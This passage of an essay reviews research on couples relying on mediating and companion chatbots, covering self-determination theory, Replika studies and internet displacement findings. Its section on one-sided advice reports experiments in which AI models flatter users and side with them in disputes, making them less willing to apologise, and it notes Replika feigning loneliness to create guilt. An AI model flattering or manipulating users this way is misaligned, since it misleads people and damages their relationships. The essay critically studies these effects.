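The participant who had become more conscious of word choice also said of the emoji, "I want to collect more thumbs-ups". In SDT terms, this would be controlled motivation, and the worry is that the person will stop making the effort when the rewards end.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. A common test, called free choice, is whether people go back to an activity when they can do something else and no reward is on offer. Rewards for taking part reduced free choice by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Positive feedback increased free choice by 0.33 standard deviations and reported interest by 0.31. According to self-determination theory, a payment can make people feel they are doing the activity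 for the payment, while people learn from sincere praise that they are good at it, which supports their need for competence.

A defender of SpeakSoftly can reply that a thumbs-up is praise, since it has no material value and appears when someone has just done what they were trying to do. This seems right for the participant who found the emoji encouraging, but less so for the one who wanted to collect them. The scoreboard probably makes collecting them more appealing.

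Psychologists also disagree about how common the harm is. *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, a reply to the 1999 analysis, concludes that rewards are generally harmless and can even increase motivation for dull tasks, though it does find harm when people expect a tangible reward for something they already enjoy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, argue that an earlier analysis with similarly reassuring results was seriously flawed. The dispute may not matter much for SpeakSoftly. Both sides find that praise can help, and few people rewrite angry messages for fun, so a thumbs-up probably wouldn't reduce their enjoyment much.

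The timing of rewards may matter more. In *The role of rewards in motivation*, a review of research on learning, Bardach and Murayama conclude that rewards can get people started on something they later find rewarding in itself, but that adding rewards then can disrupt the process. If the same holds for couples, the app should stop giving thumbs-ups once someone is managing well.

SpeakSoftly's scoring has a more basic flaw. It gives a thumbs-up for revising a message the app has intercepted, so someone who writes kindly in the first place earns nothing. To collect thumbs-ups, a person would have to keep starting with something hostile. I doubt many people would do this deliberately, but the app rewards people for correcting their messages when the goal is for them not to need correcting.

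### Neither study withdrew the help gradually

If the aim is for couples to outgrow the chatbot, the obvious method is fading, or giving less help as people improve. Neither Echo nor SpeakSoftly did this. Echo asked for support after every question, however well the couple were already doing. Jiang and colleagues call it a "cognitive orthosis", by analogy with a brace. People may need a brace for a few weeks or for life, and Echo has no procedure for determining how long a couple will need its help.

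SpeakSoftly's modes could fairly easily become a fading programme, in which a couple starts with full suggestions, moves on to the bare reminder and then turns the app off. Chan and colleagues instead varied the order of the modes to compare them. That design suited their purpose, but it can't show whether people need less help over time. The bare reminder did little for people in the experiment, but it might work better for someone who has already had weeks of practice.

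## The view that the chatbot takes the partner's place

Couples may not want to outgrow a chatbot that they find helpful. On a more pessimistic view, partners will find the chatbot easier to talk to than each other and gradually take their worries to it instead. This would be substitution, in which reliance on the chatbot rises while reliance on the partner falls.

The argument starts with how easy chatbots are to talk to. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a 2026 news item from a Finnish research institute, describes companions as always available and never judging, tiring or demanding anything in return. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher on the study it covers, argues that such support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which are messy and take effort. She says that people stop reaching out over time.

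When someone wants to talk about debts at eleven at night, their partner may be asleep, frightened by the same debts, or partly responsible for them. The partner will probably want some reassurance in return, and may bring the conversation up in an argument next month. A chatbot answers at once, and the person doesn't have to give it anything in return. People can therefore replace their partner without deciding to, by turning to the chatbot whenever a conversation looks difficult.

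Difficult conversations between partners matter a lot for closeness, which in Reis and Shaver's model depends on how the partner responds. A partner who never hears about a debt, for example, can't respond to it. When one partner confides in the chatbot instead, both also get less practice at these conversations, which makes the next one harder and the chatbot more attractive. In SDT terms, someone who already feels heard has one less reason to sit through an awkward talk.

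The worry has reached a general audience. In KQED's October 2026 podcast episode *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?*, Amelia Miller, who coaches people on their relationships with AI, sees danger in relying on bots for intimacy.

### From mediator to confidant

This argument applies most obviously to companion chatbots. A mediating chatbot should instead send partners back to each other, but it could become a confidant in a few small steps.

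Suppose a couple use a mediating chatbot together on Sunday evenings. One week, after a tense exchange, the woman asks it what the two of them should do, and it gives a sensible answer. On Wednesday her partner says something that annoys her, so she asks the chatbot on her own what he might have meant. The answer helps, and she raises the matter with him calmly that evening. A few months later she does this before most serious conversations, so he hears about her worries only after she has talked them through with the chatbot. Then one day she feels so much better after talking to it that she never mentions the problem to him.

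Each step is reasonable, and some may help the couple. Couples already take the first step: they asked Echo for advice during their only session with it. Some designers have also built in a private channel. PocketBot gave each partner a private room, and SpeakSoftly offers an analysis that the other partner can't see. If a mediator has no private mode, people can open a general assistant instead. ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a growing number of people who use AI as a dating coach or relationship expert, for instance to decode messages and draft replies.

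It is harder to say whether talking to the chatbot first is a bad sign. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed a man who kept running out of things to say to a friend. He tried out what he wanted to say on a fictional character who resembled her, and found that it helped "to get my thoughts in order". This rehearsal served the friendship. Rehearsal becomes a substitute only if the real conversations stop, and the studies of Echo, PocketBot and SpeakSoftly were too short to show whether they do.

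Knowing that the listener is a program may also hold people back. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people took part in a text version of "Fast Friends", the procedure that the "36 Questions" come from. The AI created more closeness than humans did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. A couple know that their mediator is a chatbot, so this advantage should be much smaller for them. Each partner is also choosing between the chatbot and someone they have known for years.

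### What research on Replika users shows

Much of the evidence for substitution comes from people who use the companion app Replika. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Replika forum on Reddit. They found that some users stayed attached to the chatbot even though it was making them feel worse, a pattern they call emotional dependence. When the company moved free features into a paid subscription in late 2020, one user described crying themselves to sleep over losing the one friend who wouldn't leave them.

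Some Replika users became attached partly because the chatbot seemed to demand something of them, so ease doesn't fully explain the attachment. Replika often told people that it was lonely and had missed them, and some felt guilty about neglecting it. One imagined their Replika waiting by the phone. A mediating chatbot that expresses no needs of its own wouldn't create this kind of bond, although people might still come to rely on it for other reasons.

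The posts are weak evidence that Replika displaced anyone. Laestadius and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "suicidal", so the sample can't show how common the harm was. Users who wrote about loneliness generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika. Some thought it had improved their social skills with humans. The software was also far more primitive than today's chatbots.

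Yuan and colleagues tried to measure what changes when people start using a companion chatbot. They identified 3,451 active Replika users on Reddit and collected what each person wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who hadn't posted about AI at all. Matching the groups on earlier activity and language left 1,984 Replika users in the analysis. They then used software to estimate the share of each person's posts that showed signs of loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

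Lonely and suicidal language both increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. The gaps for lonely language ranged from 63% to 106%, but most of the difference seems to come from the comparison groups sounding less lonely. The average changes that Yuan and colleagues list suggest that lonely language barely changed among Replika users (0.03) and fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the comparison groups. Suicidal language, by contrast, rose among Replika users (0.12) and fell in the other groups.

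Replika may have kept people from recovering as others did, but matching alone could also produce this pattern. To match a very lonely Replika user, researchers have to pick someone from another forum who also sounded very lonely that year. Many of those people were probably having an unusually bad year and would have sounded better the next year anyway, whereas Replika users may have had longer-lasting reasons to be lonely.

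The starting date is also a problem, because someone's first post in a Replika forum may come long after they began using the app, and something upsetting may have prompted it. In early 2023 the company removed Replika's erotic roleplay, which distressed many users, and Yuan and colleagues identified their users from posts made from January 2023 onwards. Some of the distress they detected may therefore be grief over a changed companion. That would be a sign of dependence, but not evidence that the companion had displaced other people. HIIT calls the study causal, but also reports the researchers' caution that the findings don't definitively answer whether relying on AI is good or bad for people.

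The 18 interviews come closer to what the substitution view predicts. One woman saw no need for a circle of friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. She is one of six interviewees whom Yuan and colleagues list as married or in a partnership, so the chatbot could have displaced a partner. But in the quoted remarks she talks about friends and doesn't mention her partner.

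*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* gives the view partial support. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more later reported feeling more emotionally isolated, though this was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they felt. Loneliness and chatbot use may well feed each other. Measuring how much each contributes would require experiments that assign people to use a chatbot for weeks.

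### A trade-off that students imagined

A March 2026 study in *Psychology & Marketing* seemed to offer experimental proof of this view. Petrova (2026) reported it under the headline *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*. The researchers, Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that showed deep empathy, and half about one that gave more generic replies. The students rated how they would expect to feel afterwards.

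People who read about the empathetic chatbot expected better psychological wellbeing but worse social wellbeing (their connection to friends, family and community). How close they felt to the chatbot statistically accounted for both effects. In a second experiment with 350 students, both effects were larger among those who imagined the chatbot sitting next to them in augmented reality.

These experiments recorded what students thought would happen, not effects on actual friendships, so they can't show that a chatbot harmed any. The students' answers may reflect what they had read or heard about chatbots, and the idea was already familiar from criticism of television and social media. The first experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the lower score for the empathetic version doesn't mean that students expected it to leave them more isolated than having no digital friend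 at all.

Gupta and colleagues also collected comments from real users. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, Petrova (2026) quotes one user who was "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". Such comments are direct testimony of displacement and more informative than the imagined chats, but they are too few to show how often it happens.

### Advice from a chatbot that hears one side

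When both partners are in a chat, each can correct the other's account, and the chatbot can't take one person's side without the other seeing it. Someone who consults it alone provides the only account. They may leave out the remark that started the argument, and will describe their partner's motives as they see them while angry.

The ABC News report warns that a chatbot in this position can't be objective and will probably tell people they are right. Liesel Sharabi, who directs the Relationships and Technology Lab at Arizona State University, recommends giving the chatbot as much information as possible from both sides, but doesn't think this fully solves the problem. The partner's side still comes from the person arguing with them.

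In AI, *sycophancy* means excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

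Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title).

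Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The willingness rating measured how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the agreeing AI and those who got the disagreeing one.

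| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who got the disagreeing AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the agreeing one. These messages are better evidence than the ratings, because writing an apology is closer to making one than giving a rating is.

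The live chat is the most relevant experiment for couples, and it had the smallest effect, though half a point is still a fair amount for one short conversation about a real conflict. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from flattery, because there was no neutral AI for comparison. It was left out because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disagreeing AI making people more apologetic than usual. It also isn't clear that more apology is always better, since nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone whose partner bullies them may already apologise too much.

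The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the experiments support. People who used the AI that agreed with them trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. That shows they liked it, but not that they would do worse without it.

The experiments do suggest why private advice could harm a relationship. The agreeing AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, whereas Echo asked couples to do both in its reflection phases. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when the same reply was labelled as human-written, but its agreement affected their judgment just as much. People can therefore be swayed by a listener they know is a program, even if they feel less close to it.

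A chatbot that flatters its user could start a cycle. After an argument, someone asks the chatbot who was right. It agrees with them, so they are less willing to apologise, the next conversation with their partner goes badly, and the chatbot seems even more understanding. Cheng and colleagues tested only the first part of this cycle, but the cycle is probably the best argument for the substitution view. The argument from ease is only that a chatbot is more pleasant to talk to than a partner, but a flattering chatbot could also make the partner harder to talk to.

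Better prompts might help. In the ABC News report, the investor Matt Shumer suggests asking the chatbot how the other person might be thinking about the situation and telling it not to give the answer. That would make private advice more like mediation, but people who are furious with their partner are the least likely to ask for the partner's point of view.

### Who pays for the chatbot

The hope that couples will outgrow a mediating chatbot depends on someone wanting to build one for that purpose. Academic researchers lose nothing when a couple stops using Echo, but a company that charges a monthly fee loses a customer, so it has little reason to build a chatbot that couples will stop needing.

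Couples could become dependent on the chatbot without anyone at the company wanting them to. Suppose the company tests two versions, one that answers questions about the relationship and one that asks the partners to answer them themselves. If more couples renew with the first, the company will probably keep it, regardless of what the second would have taught them.

Sycophancy may spread in a similar way. Developers train models partly on user satisfaction with replies, and participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% better. Training on such ratings would favour flattery even if nobody intended it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't fix this, and suggest that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before they are released.

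Laestadius and colleagues point out that developers stand to profit from emotional dependence. When Replika's owner put features behind a subscription, people who had grown attached to their companion had to pay to keep the relationship as it was. The proposed safeguards would reduce revenue. Yuan and colleagues suggest pausing long conversations and prompting users to call a friend, and Gupta and colleagues suggest time limits. Each of these would count as a loss to a company that judges its product by how much people use it.

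One good reply is that subscriptions can sell results, though this only works if customers can recognise the results. People pay for language courses that they hope to finish, and the dating app Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". A couple who learned to talk might recommend the chatbot to their friends. A flat monthly fee also gives a company no reason to encourage heavy use for its own sake, since every conversation costs it money. But while a couple can easily tell whether a session felt good, it's much harder for them to tell whether they'd have talked as well without the chatbot, so a product that teaches them nothing could sell as well as one that teaches them to talk.

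It is reasonable not to treat the profit motive as proof of harm, since many therapists charge by the session and so have the same incentive, and we don't usually conclude that therapy is a trap. But therapists follow professional rules, and some may have a waiting list, so they lose little income when a client leaves. Therapy is also expensive and happens by appointment, which gives clients a reason to finish. A chatbot is cheap and available at any hour, so it would probably need deliberate limits to replace the ones that therapy has by default.

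Defenders of companion chatbots also argue that a chatbot displaces no one when its user has no one to confide in. Laestadius and colleagues say it is unclear how to judge reliance on a chatbot when someone turned to it because they had few human connections. One man, who might otherwise have had no one to talk to, told Yuan and colleagues that his chatbot had told him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me".

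This reply is much weaker for mediating chatbots, because their users have partners whom the chatbot could displace. But someone who has a partner may still be unable to confide in them. If one partner regularly mocks or punishes the other for opening up, the other's private conversations with a chatbot may not take anything away from the relationship, and encouraging that person to rely more on their partner could do harm.

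## The view that reliance is harmful only when it is controlled or one-sided

Someone whose partner mocks them for opening up is probably right not to rely on that partner. Self-determination theory (SDT) can explain why. SDT researchers judge reliance by whether a person relies on someone willingly and whether that someone meets the person's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, rather than by how much the person relies on them. Applied to mediating chatbots, this standard leads to a more relaxed view than either the hope that couples will outgrow the program or the fear that it will replace the partner. A couple who still consult a chatbot after five years may be doing nothing wrong, as long as both want to and they still look after each other.

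### Dependence and autonomy

Ryan, La Guardia and colleagues (2005), in *On the interpersonal regulation of emotions*, define dependence strictly as relying on another for resources or support, and its opposite, independence, as not relying on anyone. Autonomy has a different opposite, heteronomy, which means feeling coerced or controlled by outside forces. A person can therefore depend on someone and still be autonomous.

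Psychologists haven't always kept these ideas apart. A widely used questionnaire that Hirschfeld and colleagues published in 1977 has a scale called "emotional reliance", and people who score high on it tend to have more psychological problems. But Ryan and colleagues argue that its items, such as imagining the worst when a loved one is late, measure fear of being alone and a need for approval. The questionnaire also has a scale for "assertion of autonomy", with items such as "I don't need anyone", which sounds more like detachment than autonomy.

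A survey about chatbots could easily repeat the mistake. Under the definition of dependence in self-determination theory (SDT), anyone who turns to a chatbot for comfort depends on it, whether or not they would be worse off without it.

### Who people turn to, and how they feel

Ryan and colleagues wrote their own measure of emotional reliance, the willingness to turn to a particular person for support. It lists ten situations, such as "When I am alone or depressed, I would turn to (my) ____". Two of the situations are happy ones, because people also need someone to tell good news to. In the first of three studies, students rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for their mother, father, best friend and roommate, and for "no one". The table shows how closely reliance was related to well-being, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

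| Study | People | Whom they rated | Link with well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 195 students | Parents, best friend, roommate, no one | .29 |
| 2 | 160 students | Parents, best friend, romantic partner | .36 |
| 3 | 557 students in the US, Russia, Turkey and South Korea | Family, friends | .19 (family), .16 (friends) |

These links are modest. A correlation of .29 means that reliance accounts for about 8% of the differences in well-being. But the links are all in the same direction, and students who said they would turn to no one felt less energetic. Scores on the new measure were also unrelated to the 1977 scale of the same name (−.03), so being willing to ask for comfort seems quite different from dreading its loss.

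The students relied more on a parent who listened to their point of view and less on one who tried to control their life. A mother's support for autonomy correlated at .57 with how much the student relied on her compared with other people, but at only .04 with reliance on the father. Fathers showed the same pattern (.50 and .02). These differences make it less likely that cheerful students gave everyone high ratings.

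The second study suggests why reliance might help. Students relied more on romantic partners, parents and friends who met their needs. When Ryan and colleagues took need satisfaction into account, the link between reliance and well-being fell from .33 to .08 and was no longer significant. They conclude that people benefit from relying on someone because it makes them feel connected, capable and free to be themselves.

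Mothers were an exception, because students who relied heavily on a mother who didn't meet their needs had the lowest well-being of all. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some students feel compelled to turn to their mother however she responds, which would make this a case of controlled reliance. But they hadn't predicted the result and found nothing similar for fathers, friends or romantic partners, so it may be a fluke.

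In the third study, average reliance on family ranged from 3.16 in South Korea to 4.03 in Russia, but its link with well-being was similar in all four countries. Reliance on friends was more strongly linked with well-being in the US than in the other three. All three studies surveyed students only once, so they cannot establish the direction of cause. Happy people may find it easier to ask for support, and people may think more highly of those they already turn to.

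### Does accepting dependence make people independent?

If reliance is healthy, people with someone to rely on should also cope better alone. Attachment theory, which explains adult relationships partly by the human need for security, predicts that they will, because people explore more confidently when they trust that someone will help if things go wrong. The psychologist Brooke Feeney tested this prediction in two studies of couples, reported in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007).

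*The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about the research, describes one of the tests. One partner reported how far they accepted the other's dependence, for instance by being responsive to the other's needs. The other partner worked on hard puzzles in a separate room and received instant messages containing hints, advice and sometimes whole solutions. The messages seemed to come from their partner, but an experimenter sent them. People whose partners were more accepting of dependence solved more of the puzzles alone and were more likely to reject the help.

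Feeney also followed couples for six months. According to the summary in Feeney and Collins (2019), *The importance of relational support for attachment and exploration needs*, people whose partners had been available while they discussed an important goal were more likely to have achieved it by the end, and had also become more independent.

The experimenter controlled the messages but could not assign people an accepting partner. It's easier to accept the needs of someone who rarely has any, so some partners may have been accepting because the other person was already capable. The follow-up shows whether acceptance or capability came first during the study, but not which came first earlier in the relationship.

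A chatbot that is available when needed is different from one that helps constantly. Knowing that help is available might make a couple brave enough to start a hard conversation unaided, because they could open the chatbot if it went badly. But Feeney and Collins also report that when spouses took over an activity or gave unneeded advice, their partners lost self-esteem and did worse at the task. In Live Science's *The Scientific Secret to Strong Relationships*, Feeney suggests that insensitive support makes people depend on others either too much or too little. A chatbot that adds a suggestion to every exchange may be more like the intrusive spouse than the available one.

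Thinking about a partner's help may also make people try less hard. The Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?* describes experiments by Fitzsimons and Finkel. People who had thought about how their partner helped them with health and fitness planned to put less effort into it the following week. In a second experiment, 74 students could play with an engaging puzzle before a task meant to improve their university performance. Those who had thought about their partner's help with academic goals put the task off for longer.

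These findings don't necessarily contradict Feeney's. A reminder of someone's help may make people relax for an afternoon, while years of dependable help make them more confident. But a couple might try less hard to find the right words because the chatbot will supply them. In the same experiments, thinking about the partner's help also made people more devoted to the partner, which partly makes up for the lost effort. If couples reacted the same way to a chatbot, they would become more devoted to the chatbot instead of each other.

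### Why someone relies, and on whom

Whether a motive is autonomous or controlled is a separate matter from whether the person relies on their partner or on a chatbot. Take an imaginary couple, Nadia and Tom:

| | Relying on the partner | Relying on the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Autonomous** | Tom tells Nadia about a bad review at work because he wants her to know how he is. | Nadia and Tom open the chatbot most Sundays because they both think they talk better with it. |
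| **Controlled** | Tom tells Nadia about the review because she goes cold on him when he keeps things from her. | Tom joins the Sunday chat because Nadia gets angry if he refuses. |

Echo's designers hope that couples will internalise supportive talk and stop needing the program, which is the outcome in the top-left cell. But Nadia and Tom's Sunday habit can be just as fully internalised and just as lasting. Internalisation makes the chatbot redundant only if the couple internalises something they can do without it.

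This is awkward for designers who follow SDT, because a chatbot that is better by the theory's standards may be harder to outgrow. If Tom used the chatbot only because of nagging or a points system, he would probably stop when the pressure stopped, whereas a better chatbot gives him his own reasons to continue.

It also affects what researchers can learn from a questionnaire. The Echo study asked people why they share thoughts and feelings with their partner. Tom could truthfully answer that he values being open in his relationship, even if he is open only on Sundays with the chatbot running. To place a couple in the table, researchers would need to ask one question about why the partners talk to each other and another about why they open the chatbot, then check what the couple does without it.

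Nadia and Tom may well be in more than one cell at once. Perhaps the Sunday chats give Tom the nerve to mention the review on a Wednesday, so using the chatbot willingly has led him to rely more on Nadia. Or he might save it for Sunday because that's when they talk about feelings. SDT is compatible with either, since it is better at explaining why a habit lasts than how one habit affects another.

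*When Thinking Is Outsourced*, a study of Chinese university students who use generative AI, gives this view some support, though it did not look at relationships. Students motivated more by interest in learning than by outside rewards reported giving up less of their own thinking to AI (β = −.35), while how often they used AI made no significant difference. But students who handed over deeper kinds of work reported giving up more (β = .25), even after the researchers accounted for motivation, so good motives may offer only partial protection. The study also measured motives for learning, not for using AI. For couples, the equivalent would be wanting to understand each other rather than enjoying the chatbot.

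### When one partner insists

A mediating chatbot needs both partners to take part, but one may be keener than the other. Suppose Nadia found the chatbot and thinks it saved the relationship, while Tom thinks it's silly. He joins in because she is warm to him on the evenings when he does and distant when he doesn't. The *Relationships* page of the theory's website calls this conditional regard. Tom has to give up some autonomy to get closeness, and according to the page, more of one can't make up for losing the other.

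Tom's reluctance is likely to show in what he writes. Feeney and Collins review research in which people who helped their partner out of obligation, or to avoid sanctions, tended to give worse care, either unresponsive or over-involved. His reluctance may also affect how he asks for help. *Social Support in Intimate Relationships* (2017), a study of 80 couples, found that people with more autonomous reasons for being in the relationship asked for support more directly and positively, and got more of it. But that study measured motives for the relationship as a whole. Tom may be with Nadia willingly and just hate the chatbot, in which case they might do better if she dropped it.

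The chatbot can do little about this, because the pressure comes from Nadia. A designer could have the chatbot ask each partner privately whether they want to continue, but a private channel also makes it easier for one partner to start confiding in the chatbot alone.

Many habits that people value began with someone else's nagging, and SDT allows that Tom may come to value the chats too if Nadia explains why they matter to her and accepts an occasional no. If he doesn't, he'll presumably stop when she stops insisting. Nadia values the chats, so she may carry on without him. The mediator would then become her private adviser, even though the software hadn't changed.

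### Whether a chatbot can take a person's place

A trial could put "chatbot" in the blank in Ryan and colleagues' questionnaire. Relying on a friend seems to be good for people. If that is because it satisfies their needs, relying on a chatbot that satisfies the same needs should be good for them too. The *Relationships* page already includes this argument for pets. Owners who see a pet as a close other may get comfort from it after a rejection, much as they would from a person.

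Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, compare what companion chatbots and close relationships do for people. People feel understood by chatbots and get useful emotional support and advice from them, and some use them to explore sides of themselves they'd hide from others. In one experiment Smith and colleagues review, people preferred a supportive conversation with ChatGPT to an unsupportive one with a human, which is relevant to anyone with a dismissive partner.

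Chatbots can't collect the children or hold someone's hand, and at the time of the review they often forgot what users had told them. Smith and colleagues expect technology to remove many of these limits. A chatbot's attention is also less valuable because everybody gets it. In another experiment they review, people talked for 20 minutes with a human in person, a human online or a Replika chatbot. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the humans more and found them more responsive.

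Smith and colleagues regard the lack of mutuality as the biggest difference between a chatbot and a close relationship. People in close relationships also give support, make sacrifices and negotiate, but a chatbot, unlike even a pet, has no real needs for anyone to attend to. This matters because giving support seems to be good for people. According to the *Relationships* page, meeting a close other's needs satisfies the giver's own. Deci, La Guardia and colleagues (2006) made this case for close friends in *On the benefits of giving as well as receiving autonomy support*. Smith and colleagues also cite work that links giving support to lower mortality.

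A designer could have the chatbot pretend to need its user. Smith and colleagues describe a three-week study in which a chatbot that talked about itself led people to disclose more and feel closer to it. But users who feel sorry for a chatbot that claims to be lonely cannot help it.

Couples who use a mediating chatbot are in a better position than the people Smith and colleagues have in mind, because they still have each other to support. The harm arises when one partner takes a worry to the chatbot instead of to the other. If Nadia tells it about her mother's illness and never mentions it to Tom, she may get all the comfort she needs, but Tom loses the chance to comfort her, and nothing replaces that. A survey of Nadia's feelings alone would miss this loss.

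More mutual dependence is not always better. *Fostering Attachment Security*, a study of couples, found that partners became more secure when they often faced situations in which their interests matched, but situations of mutual dependence seemed to make people more anxious. Some couples may find it a relief to handle a few worries without going through each other.

### Diaries and counsellors

People have long relied on one-sided ways of confiding, such as diaries and counselling. Few people would say that keeping a diary means neglecting a spouse, and counselling is useful partly because clients can say something upsetting without having to look after the listener. So the one-sidedness of a chatbot can't be harmful in itself. Users miss the benefits of giving support in return, but this becomes a serious loss only if the chatbot takes up a large share of their confiding.

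Dependence on therapists is a concern, though, and researchers disagree about whether it is a side-effect of treatment or a useful part of it. *Patients’ care dependency in mental health care* introduces a questionnaire to help answer that question. It separates three things: deferring to the therapist and needing their advice, needing contact and dreading the end of treatment, and believing that only this therapist or treatment can help.

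*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* followed people with depression through an intensive day programme. Their dependence on care fell during treatment. Patients who were more dependent at the start may have done worse, and in the main analysis the aspect of dependence that seemed to predict this was the belief that nothing else could help. The data sets were small, so this finding is tentative. If it applies to couples, feeling able to talk about money only with the chatbot would be much more worrying than simply liking to talk with it.

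### Who sets the terms

In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel analysed 90 papers on technology and disabled people's social lives and arrived at a stricter test than willingness. One of these papers described blind and sighted partners who worked things out together in advance so that the blind partner could later manage alone. In other cases people wanted help, and some wheelchair users preferred a carer to do a task when using a device took too much effort. Jang and colleagues conclude that neither independence nor interdependence is the right goal for everyone, and that what matters is whether the person can choose between them and set the terms. They reserve the word "dependence" for cases where somebody else sets the terms, whether the person is alone with a machine or has human help.

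By this standard, a couple who use a chatbot willingly can still be dependent, because the company decides what it costs, what it remembers and how it behaves. Most Replika users had presumably chosen their companions freely, but they had no say in the removal of erotic roleplay. Smith and colleagues report that negative posts on Reddit stayed more frequent for nearly a month afterwards. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, former users compared the loss to a death.

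Most couples could stop using a mediating chatbot more easily than a disabled person could give up an essential device, so the terms matter less to them. The terms would matter more to a couple who relied on it for all their difficult conversations. A partner can also change without asking, but Nadia can at least confront Tom about it.

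## What research on social media and games shows about motives and dependence

Researchers had much the same dispute about earlier technologies. Some expected harm from the number of hours people spent on the internet, Facebook or video games. Others thought people's reasons for using them and what was missing from the rest of their lives mattered more. None of these technologies works like a mediating chatbot, but researchers have studied them for much longer.

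### Does time online replace time with people?

According to the displacement hypothesis, time online replaces time with family and friends. The rival view is that people mostly go online to talk to people they already know, so online contact adds to their relationships, as the telephone did.

Early evidence suggested that internet use displaced other social contact. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pennsylvania households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with family at home. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet largely to communicate, which is usually good for them.

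This study doesn't seem to show that internet use causes harm, although *In defense of the internet* treats it as the one early study that did. The researchers gave every family a computer, so they could compare heavy users only with light ones. A teenager who has just fallen out with friends may go online more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other.

Most of the harm then disappeared. For *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) surveyed 208 members of the original families again, two to three years after they had first gone online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who used the internet more became more depressed in the first 12 to 18 months, but less depressed after that. The link with loneliness also disappeared, leaving only the link with stress. One possible reason is that people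 could now reach their own friends and relatives online, since the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. They may also have learned to fit the internet into their lives. A study that follows the same families can't separate these explanations.

The same team also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. To run an experiment, they offered free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers, but within six months 84% of the other half had got online, so they again compared heavier users with lighter ones. This time the heavier users gained larger social circles and spent more time with friends and family face to face, though the effects were small (β = .09 to .15). As people got online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

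Within these averages, extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. People with more support from others also tended to benefit more. Kraut and colleagues call this pattern "rich get richer". Since the same number of hours can go with opposite outcomes, hours alone are a poor measure of harm.

However, that doesn't show that motives make the difference. Kiesler and colleagues' results didn't change significantly when they took into account what people used the internet for, such as keeping up with family or meeting strangers in chat rooms. But a purpose isn't quite a motive in SDT's sense, since one person may email their mother gladly and another out of guilt.

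If the pattern holds for mediating chatbots, couples who already talk easily will gain the most, and struggling couples may gain nothing or get worse. The opposite is also possible. Kiesler and colleagues mention research in which cancer patients with supportive spouses could be harmed by joining a peer support group. They had wondered whether going online would also harm people with strong relationships, but found no sign of it. The support group resembles a chatbot more closely than the internet of 1998 does, because it gave patients an alternative to confiding in their spouses.

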